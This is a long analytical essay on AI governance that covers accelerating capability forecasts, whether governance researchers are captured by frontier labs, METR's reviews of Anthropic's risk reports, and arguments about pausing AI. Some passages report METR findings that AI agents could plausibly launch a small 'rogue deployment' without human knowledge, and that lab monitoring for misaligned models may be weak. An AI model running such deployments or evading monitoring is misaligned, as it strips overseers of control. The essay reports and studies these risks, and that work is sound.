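This calculation includes the money the rules would cost but not the chance that they make a disaster more likely. By the same method, a 0.1 per cent chance that the rules cause a billion deaths would cancel the entire benefit. Green-Lowe does address some of the ways this might happen. He doubts that companies would move abroad, because they already accept the high rents and taxes of places like Silicon Valley, and their scarce experts might refuse to go. He also doubts that audits would leave the market to a few very large companies, because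 a company that can spend a billion dollars on computing can afford a million for an audit.

These replies are convincing for mild rules. It is hard to see how protecting whistleblowers would make extinction more likely, and a researcher who wants years of further study before supporting such a law should explain what the study could find. The replies are less convincing for a halt to AI development, which would affect competition between states and need much more intrusive enforcement. Whether action on AI is good or bad depends on the action, so a person can consistently support audits today while remaining unsure about a pause.

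Some people advised Green-Lowe to wait because AI changes so quickly that any law would soon be out of date. His organisation's bill covered models based on how much computing went into them. He admits that such a threshold could become obsolete, but the bill would have set up an office to revise it. His better point is that waiting for a technology to settle down makes sense only if it will. He expected change to get faster, which would make the problem worse for anyone drafting a law later. A law that worked for a few years would still have protected people during those years.

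### How long a decision can wait

How much harm a delay does depends largely on when the opportunity to act will end, and forecasts of that date shifted sharply in November 2026. METR estimated that the rate of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treated this as its most important new evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that an AI researcher good enough for a company to prefer it to the best human team would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance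 of an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred from METR's report had been less than 4 per cent.

Other measurements support the same conclusion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own code. Prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. METR measures how long the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time would take a human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

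Such figures call for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests that models are still weak at research that requires judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

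Forecasters can also overreact to a few months of data. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalled predicting in January that the best model would manage 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. In November METR reported up to 27 hours for public models. METR had changed its tasks, so the numbers are hard to compare, but the January forecast no longer looks much too low.

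Even with this uncertainty, the chance that important options will close within a year is now too large to ignore. Suppose it is 50 per cent, spread evenly over the year. A year-long study would then lose half the value of acting, so in the table above even a perfect study would do no better than acting at once. A six-week study would lose only about 6 per cent, and if it caught half the harmful cases, the grant would be worth about 28 units instead of 20. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger objection to long research programmes than to a few weeks of checking.

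Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher, seems to have changed his position as the evidence changed. In 2023 he said that slowing AI down would probably need clearer evidence of danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until safety and security are much better. This change is some evidence that his earlier caution was not an excuse for delay.

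Short timelines are also a problem for slow kinds of action. In May 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that a bill with massive support might lead to working rules by October 2027, 29 months later. On that schedule, a similar bill introduced in December 2026 would take effect in about May 2029. He thought building a mass movement first would take perhaps three years. If the AI Futures Project is right, both would come too late to affect the first AI systems that can replace human researchers, and only decisions that companies or governments can make within months would matter.

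One such decision is whether AI companies should pause development themselves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the companies would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits would be great.

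Lifland's plan partly addresses sign uncertainty, since governments and companies could end the pause if it went badly. But they couldn't undo all of its effects. A company that stopped for three months would lose three months of its lead over any rival that kept working, and Alexander's backup plan uses that lead for last-minute safety research.

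## Whether governance research accommodates frontier labs

Governments that have to act within months need to know what the newest AI models can do, and most of that knowledge is inside the labs. Outside researchers can help governments obtain it, but critics doubt that these researchers are independent enough. They charge that research institutes accommodate the labs by studying rules the labs can accept, because the institutes share funders, staff and friends with the labs and depend on them for access.

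Some ties between governance researchers and frontier labs are on record, so the dispute is mostly about whether those ties lead researchers to propose mild rules, which they can also do for honest reasons. People who study regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own ends, face the same difficulty. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues call a policy capture only if it harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence, so a rule that suits the labs may still be a good one.

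### Money, jobs, access and questions

Ties to the labs could affect research in at least four ways, the simplest of which is through money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that the main donors behind Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Grant applicants might guess, without being told, that calling for Anthropic to be shut down could hurt their chances.

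But an investor in Anthropic doesn't profit from every weak rule, because a strict rule that Anthropic already meets might hurt its rivals more. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to have their existing practices written into law, which spares them new spending and forces competitors to match them. If financial interest biases research, researchers with Coefficient grants should be most lenient towards Anthropic and the rules it favours, not towards the industry in general.

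The prospect of a job could have a similar effect, since anyone who hopes to join a lab has a reason not to annoy it. Good evidence for this would be that people who later joined labs had written milder papers than colleagues with similar views who never joined one. Even then, the labs might have hired people who already agreed with them. The same former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back people whose sincere convictions already suit them. Officials then hear more often from experts the companies like, even though nobody has changed their mind.

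A lab also decides which outsiders may see its unreleased models and internal records. Evaluators who offend the lab may lose the access that makes their work valuable, so they may soften their wording to keep it.

Labs' influence over the choice of questions would be the hardest to detect, because every paper could still be honest and accurate. Researchers might work on tests that a company can run before it releases a model, because companies will cooperate with that, and never work out how a government could halt a training run. That would leave governments with too few options.

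### Interviews, paper counts and news reports

Most of the evidence on these routes concerns companies, universities and governments, not independent institutes. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Academic capture, in which companies influence universities through funding, computing power and jobs, came up in 10. Information management, in which companies withhold what they know or release it selectively, came up in 9.

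Those numbers show how many experts thought a route important, not how often it changed anyone's conclusions. The table may have prompted some answers, and the sample wasn't random. Most of the experts did not think capture had already happened in American AI policy, although many worried about the industry's influence. The remarks closest to the charge came from three experts, who said think tanks could have the same problems as universities. One of the three, who worked at a British think tank, thought independent funding would help.

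The study itself is a small piece of evidence against the charge. Its lead author was a fellow at RAND, which, according to Gyges, has run a grant programme with Coefficient Giving's money. RAND still published a detailed account of how AI companies try to influence policy.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines which topics AI companies and universities choose to study. It covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, 383 from five large companies and 795 from six American universities. Strauss and colleagues sorted the papers by topic with the help of an OpenAI model and found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed systems, such as misinformation,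 persuasion and errors in medicine or finance.

This fits the idea that companies avoid research that might embarrass their products, but the universities' figure was only 6 per cent. If commercial incentives alone explained the neglect, academics should have done much more of this work. Strauss and colleagues give another reason that applies to academics: companies hold the records of how deployed systems behave. When companies give academics access, they typically restrict what the academics can see and require approval before publication. Limited access may therefore influence which questions researchers choose, even when no company pays them.

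The study samples no independent institutes and counts a great deal of technical safety work as "governance research". It also suggests that researchers without lab money don't automatically take up the pause advocates' questions, since three foundations supported the study and its main recommendations are for outside access to data about products already on sale.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues studied how companies influence governments. They listed 27 patterns of capture from earlier literature and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, most commonly narratives that portray regulation as needless red tape, and violations or contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright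 and labour law.

A count like this depends on what journalists noticed, and it can't show whether a think tank softened a proposal. But Birhane and colleagues also describe evidence that AI companies have retaliated against researchers, whistleblowers and lawmakers. Fear of retaliation could silence even an institute that takes no money from the industry.

### Grantees who criticise the labs

Muehlhauser replied directly on behalf of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Some readers seemed to doubt that the foundation's staff and grantees often criticised frontier labs, so he posted examples that a colleague had collected, which he called a convenience sample.

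Another reader questioned two of the names. One was a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Muehlhauser's colleague found that the foundation had never funded Future Perfect, so Muehlhauser withdrew that journalist and another, and offered a similar criticism by an actual grantee. The other name the reader questioned was Eric Neyman, who had objected to Leahy and Alfour's allegations of bad faith. Muehlhauser kept him on the list because the foundation had funded his employer, the Alignment Research Center, and would consider doing so again. The reader accepted this, and recalled that the Center had avoided the foundation's money for a time because of conflicts of interest.

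The corrected list disproves the claim that grantees never criticise labs, but it can't show whether they do so less than they would with other funders. Testing that would require comparing grantees with researchers in similar jobs who had no such grant. The comparison would also have to account for how severe the criticism was, because it is much easier to complain that a lab broke a promise than to say that the lab should close.

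In the same discussion, a participant who knew the foundation well agreed that it was happy to work with people who criticised it. But he guessed that criticising its main donor was riskier and could affect whether someone got a grant. If he is right, researchers may feel free to attack the labs but not to discuss their funders' interests.

Muehlhauser's policy ideas also count against a simple version of the charge. The licences and emergency shutdown powers he suggested in 2023 would have constrained every frontier lab, including the one his foundation's donors had invested in.

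### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

METR provides a better test, because it has many of the ties that worry critics and publishes judgements on a named lab. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Open Philanthropy had funded. It also received $10 million from the RAND programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended this money for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

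METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from people who work at frontier labs. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges correctly objects that tokens are worth cash. METR reports on its *Updates* page that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably buy much of what it now gets free, but it could not buy access to unreleased models if the labs refused.

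METR also worked out an early version of the responsible scaling policies that Leahy and Gabe objected to, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea.

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 suggest that these ties did not make it timid. In February Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. METR reached the same verdict after allowing for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

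The October review was harsher about methods. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from models acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Non-public examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

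METR published two more documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The other was the assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

Access clearly helped METR with these findings. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded in the private version of the same report that the total might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. A critic without access could have suspected that the public wording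 was too reassuring, but could hardly have shown it.

The timing was also bad for Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) records in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company had filed papers for a sale of shares by late October. An evaluator anxious to please the company would have had good reason to be vague that month.

A critic could reply that METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which is the conclusion the company needed. But METR's reason was that the models were too weak to do much harm, which gives Anthropic little credit and will stop being reassuring as models improve. METR's conclusions also didn't obviously soften as its access grew, though a handful of reviews on different subjects can't settle that.

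### What a company may remove

Gyges's more serious objection is that outside evaluators have too little power over the labs. Amodei proposed in September that frontier labs give evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. It can say publicly that a risk report is inadequate, but it can't delay a model's release until the company improves the report.

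METR has been candid about how this dependence affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before agreeing to the release of its private information.

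A company's unannounced withdrawal can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten companies took part in such an exercise, three did badly, and two of those three withdrew. Readers would see one bad result among eight companies instead of three among ten. METR's report names four participants, and outsiders cannot tell whether there was once a fifth.

METR also says that its need for good relations with companies made it slow to contest redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Cutting weak claims is normal editing, but it becomes a problem if evaluators judge unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones. METR doesn't say whether it cut flattering claims on the same grounds.

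Anthropic has since offered better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. By that standard, METR's free tokens are at least awkward, as are the equipment and office space that Anthropic has supplied to the six METR employees, as described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot suppress the evaluators' conclusions, but it can still require them to remove some of the evidence, so the headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), which announced that the company would not be able to silence them, is only partly right.

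| METR's work in 2026 | What companies could do to it | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk report | Leave silently, or redact private information | Small rogue deployments were plausible |
| October review of misalignment risk | Veto or redact the review; Anthropic did neither | Risk was probably low, but the company's case was "far from adequate" |
| November review of automated research | Redact private information | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold |
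| November assessment of acceleration | Redact private information; Anthropic removed most of the best evidence | Progress was about twice as fast |

Anthropic's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much of it readers can see. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review but removed nothing, although METR made minor changes after hearing its comments. It had no veto over the November assessment but redacted most of METR's best evidence. One likely reason is that the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw much more, so Anthropic had more to withhold.

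Anthropic said that the redactions were meant to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Pause advocates should take this reason seriously, since publishing a lab's best methods for faster research would work against slowing AI down. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. METR can tell which purpose a given redaction served because it saw the material, but outsiders can't. METR was free to tell readers that Anthropic had made important redactions, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

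OpenAI has similar powers under the agreements it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR and three other organisations will assess its work and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If AI research is accelerating as METR believes, a delay of a few months could do as much damage as a redaction.

A lab that can choose its evaluators might also come to prefer lenient ones. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with more. However, having several evaluators also makes it harder for one friendly reviewer to hide a problem. While companies keep these powers, readers should give more weight to an evaluator's unwelcome findings than to its reassuring ones.

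### Limits that the labs propose

Labs have also begun to propose limits on themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

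A charitable reader could conclude that labs are accepting a real constraint. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded within days by publishing his company's figures on the measure and offering to collaborate. Labs have also accepted costs before. Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's list of safety measures that hurt Anthropic commercially, including its support for SB 53 in California and its strong safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to act.

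A sceptic will see labs choosing their own constraint before a government chooses one for them. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed the measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Kaplan, a friendly rival, argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward and can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. A lab could then stay within the limit while building something more dangerous.

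Labs have also abandoned promises of this kind. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms Mowshowitz lists, says that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Calvin also objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no bill.

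Altman and Brockman may sincerely fear losing control of AI and still prefer a limit that they helped to design. For everyone else, the important questions are who decides whether the safeguards are adequate and what happens to a lab that goes ahead without them. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. But evaluators whom the lab can dismiss can only report that the lab has broken its commitment, and they may have to leave out some of the evidence.

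Proposals like these could also influence what governance researchers study. An executive at an American think tank told Wei and colleagues that when companies announce their own safety practices, they essentially set the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Institutes could spend years refining a measure of capability that the labs had picked, and governments would still be unable to stop a lab from exceeding a limit based on it. A more independent research programme would study how to enforce limits that the labs opposed.

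## Whether deliberation favours a small elite and inaction

Any limit on AI needs a rule for what a lab may do while people are still debating it. Under a permissive rule, the lab may build or release a system unless someone stops it. Under an approval rule, the lab must wait until someone approves. Pause advocates and accelerationists both complain that endless deliberation lets a few people decide everyone else's future. Both can be right, because pause advocates are describing the permissive rule and accelerationists are describing the approval rule.

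### One decision under two rules

Suppose a company has built a medical AI that would save 1,000 lives a month. There is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden flaw that would kill 100,000 people soon after its release, or 10,000 expected deaths. A panel of experts can find out whether the flaw is there, and the company could then fix it immediately. The table shows the expected deaths from the flaw or from waiting for the panel.

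| | Panel takes six months | Panel takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive rule | 10,000 from the flaw | 10,000 from the flaw |
| Approval rule | 6,000 from the delay | 12,000 from the delay |

Under the permissive rule, the company releases the system at once and any flaw does its damage before the panel reports, so even excellent work by the panel saves nobody. A company wanting to avoid interference would gladly fund a longer study. Under the approval rule, a six-month study is worthwhile, but a year-long one causes more deaths than it prevents. Someone who merely disliked the product could then block it by asking for more evidence.

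American labs don't need anyone's approval to train a larger model, so the pause advocates' complaint fits the present situation better. Accelerationists mostly object to what licences or a moratorium would do. But new medicines, including any that AI discovers, already need approval, so part of the delay that accelerationists worry about would remain even if nobody regulated AI.

A government could also combine the rules by giving the panel a deadline. If the company could go ahead unless the panel objected within six months, at most 6,000 people would die because of the delay, and nobody could extend it by asking for another study.

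### The accelerationists' case

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is the best-known critic of the approval rule. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that the suppressed AI would have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". He particularly attacks the precautionary principle, which roughly means holding back a new technology until someone shows that it is safe. He says it would have prevented almost all progress since people first used fire, and blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale.

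Andreessen also distrusts the people who would do the deliberating. He calls credentialed experts "unelected, and unaccountable", and says they never suffer the consequences of their mistakes. He thinks markets do better because they draw on knowledge scattered among millions of people, which no central planner could collect. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported on an earlier essay of his that divided AI's critics into "Baptists", who spread a moral panic, and "Bootleggers", who take advantage of it. The names come from Prohibition, when Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the ban. Pause advocates are similarly suspicious of labs that propose their own regulations.

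A reply in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI could end. The second question is the better one, because a pause on the most capable general models could spare specialised medical systems but would still delay whatever the general models might have discovered.

Failing to invent a cure is not murder, but accelerationists have a more careful version of the point. A government that forbids research is more like someone who holds back a surgeon than someone who never became one. Many people who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it would agree that this makes the government more responsible for the deaths. But the comparison leaves out that this surgeon would be operating on everyone at once, including people who never agreed to it, and that the operation could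 kill them all.

The effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement makes a more abstract argument. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of its founding texts, claims that officials can't steer a society because it is chaotic, they see only part of it, and they rely on models simple enough for people to understand. It adds that central control has a single point of failure, since corruption at the top affects everything below, and that competition copes better because it tries many things at once and keeps what works. The text compares this to evolution, in which a population adapts faster when its members vary more, and predicts that a society that tries to stand still will fail catastrophically.

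This is a reasonable argument for letting many companies try different kinds of medical software, but it is much weaker for superintelligence, because people can learn from trial and error only if they survive the errors. And if officials can't predict the effects of a regulation, companies presumably can't predict the effects of a machine smarter than they are.

The movement also gives a different reason from Andreessen's for going faster. It wants to follow the "will of the universe" towards greater intelligence and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future without human beings need not be a failure. One reader compared this to a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the ecosystem needs her nutrients. Deaths among people waiting for a cure support Andreessen's argument for speed, but they do little to support the argument of someone who is content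 to see machines replace those people.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes an economic case for acceleration, mainly that it would benefit billions of people now alive through faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider choice of products.

### Bostrom's estimate of the best delay

The most detailed calculation comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette.

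His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately, building it now increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

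A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom then models a delay during which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
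| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless when safety research achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough when it works very fast. The longest waits come in between. In this model, it is best to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk that a launch kills everyone. If r is 10 per cent, the best time to launch under the model is when that risk has fallen to about 19 per cent.

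That result depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets it at 2.5 per cent a year, because he assumes a constant rate that gives people 40 more years on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year. With that rate in the same formula, it is best to wait until the risk is about 6 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, this takes about 11 years instead of 8 months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the model clearly overstates how many people would die in the next few years of waiting.

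When safety progress is slow, the best launch date also depends on values. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, waiting 29 years is best. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

Bostrom's more elaborate models favour moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing before its full release. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they can study the actual system, so the best pause often comes at that point and lasts months or a few years. He would also let test results determine how long the pause lasts. The paper is therefore an odd choice for arguing against all deliberation. Bostrom says that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a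 clumsy pause could backfire.

### Who would be deciding

Bostrom also explains how an approval rule could cause permanent delay without anyone intending it. A swimmer who dreads cold water can decide every minute to get in a minute later. Even without such procrastination, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, and their equally healthy successors would then prefer the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one dominant country or an international body controlled the timing.

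The accelerationists' complaint is strongest when it connects the elite with the inaction. In Bostrom's model, people who are old, ill or poor usually gain from an earlier AI launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. A panel of healthy professionals in their forties might give too little weight to a dying patient's interests.

The permissive rule also leaves the decision to unrepresentative people, though different ones. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. An ageing executive who hoped to live for centuries could therefore launch a system too early for everyone else's good, even without caring about profit.

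Häggström (2026) objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent, and calls the omission elitist. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that most people would accept anything like a 20 per cent chance of being killed in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000, whatever Bostrom's model implies about their interests.

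Häggström's requirement would have billions of people vote on a launch. Nobody has organised a vote like that, so for now the requirement would amount to a ban. People who would die during the wait haven't consented to waiting either. But voters can end a pause they come to regret, while they can't undo their own extinction, which is a good reason to demand much wider agreement for a launch than for a temporary halt.

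He also complains that Bostrom counts only people now alive. Bostrom made the classic argument for counting future people in 2003, when he calculated that, for a utilitarian who cares about everyone who might ever live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay that long loses only a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. On this view, the deaths that Andreessen describes are terrible but can't justify even a small increase in the risk of extinction.

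The same 2003 article said that someone who cares only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might die before the benefits arrived. The 2026 paper develops that argument, so it doesn't reverse the earlier position. Defenders of caution can't use the 10-million-year figure to justify every delay, because a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the total risk. A ten-year pause that cut the risk from AI by one percentage point would increase the total risk if it also left the world exposed to a 0.2 per cent annual risk of other catastrophes that AI would have prevented.

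### The long reflection

Some philosophers have proposed a much longer period of deliberation, called the "long reflection". Once humanity had made its own extinction very unlikely, it would work out what is valuable before starting anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Toby Ord suggested spending centuries or more on this, and Will MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years.

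The economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues against the proposal in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. Irreversible change is normal, he says, because many small decisions by ordinary people add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require something like a world government, with far more intrusive powers than it would need to prevent nuclear war. People who grew up under that government would come to think that a static world was right. If ending the reflection required a broad consensus, a small group could refuse, and the reflection might never end.

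A related worry is that halting material progress would damage moral progress. People who misunderstand the world suffer for it in war and trade, and a society without such pressures might adopt ideas because they are fashionable or flattering. Without economic growth, people can get richer only at someone else's expense, so they might use moral arguments mainly to win a larger share. Japan, for example, shut itself off from most of the world for more than two centuries without making any obvious moral breakthrough.

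Competition doesn't reliably lead people to better moral views, though. The slave trade was profitable, and some historians think Britain lost money by abolishing slavery. MacAskill's version of the long reflection would also keep ideas under some outside pressure, since he wants different societies to try different ways of living and people to move fairly freely between them. Part of the disagreement is about values. Hanson sees much to like in a future of fast-changing, competing copies of human minds, while some supporters of the long reflection regard it as a nightmare.

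This has little bearing on whether to pause AI now. The long reflection would begin only after the main dangers had passed, and a ban on training the largest models would let science, trade and elections continue. A person can want a two-year pause and think a million-year one is absurd. But Hanson's point about vetoes applies to both, because the people who impose a halt may not want to lift it. An expiry date would help. If a pause ended after two years unless legislators voted to renew it, its supporters would have to keep making their case.

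### What the public hears and what it wants

Pause advocates object to the small circle that decides what everyone else hears about AI. The field had a sensible reason for keeping quiet, since it feared that talk of powerful AI would start a race to build it. That fear was justified. Transformer points out that Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about superintelligence was part of the reason OpenAI was founded.

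Secrecy also reduced trust in the field. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, insularity was among the main complaints. One of them, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that outsiders find it hard to trust people's stated motives when those motives so often lead to the same results as seeking power. Daniel Filan of METR asked how it would look if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

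Experts should have more say on the factual questions they are better placed to judge, such as how fast safety research is reducing the risk or whether an inspector could detect a secret training run. But they have no special authority on how much danger to accept for the sake of a cure, or how to weigh a grandparent's interests against a child's. Bostrom's waiting times depend on both kinds of question, so experts who chose a launch date by themselves would be making moral decisions for everyone else.

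Polls suggest that the public is more worried about AI than American policy implies. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported more regulation of AI, and that more people were concerned than excited about it. In a recent NBC News poll cited by Transformer, voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. These polls are evidence against Andreessen's suggestion that caution is a fashion among the elite.

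Polls support pause advocates less than they might hope. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Pause advocates could fairly reply that people can't rank a danger highly if the experts who believe in it don't mention it. About two-thirds of Americans in the Pew survey had not heard a lot about AI. The public doesn't find the subject absurd, either. In an international survey that included the United States, Britain and France, between 40 and 56 per cent of people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and fewer than 13 per cent disagreed.

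Someone who tells a pollster they want more regulation has not chosen between an audit, a licence and a treaty, and may not know these options exist. Anton Leicht, a commentator who opposes building a mass movement, thinks expert credibility and this vague public support are the field's two best assets. He is also wary of explaining extinction risk to people who lack the background to contribute, though he admits he has no solution to the gap between insiders and everyone else. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, answers that Congress will deal with AI in any case, and that whoever organises voters will influence what it does.

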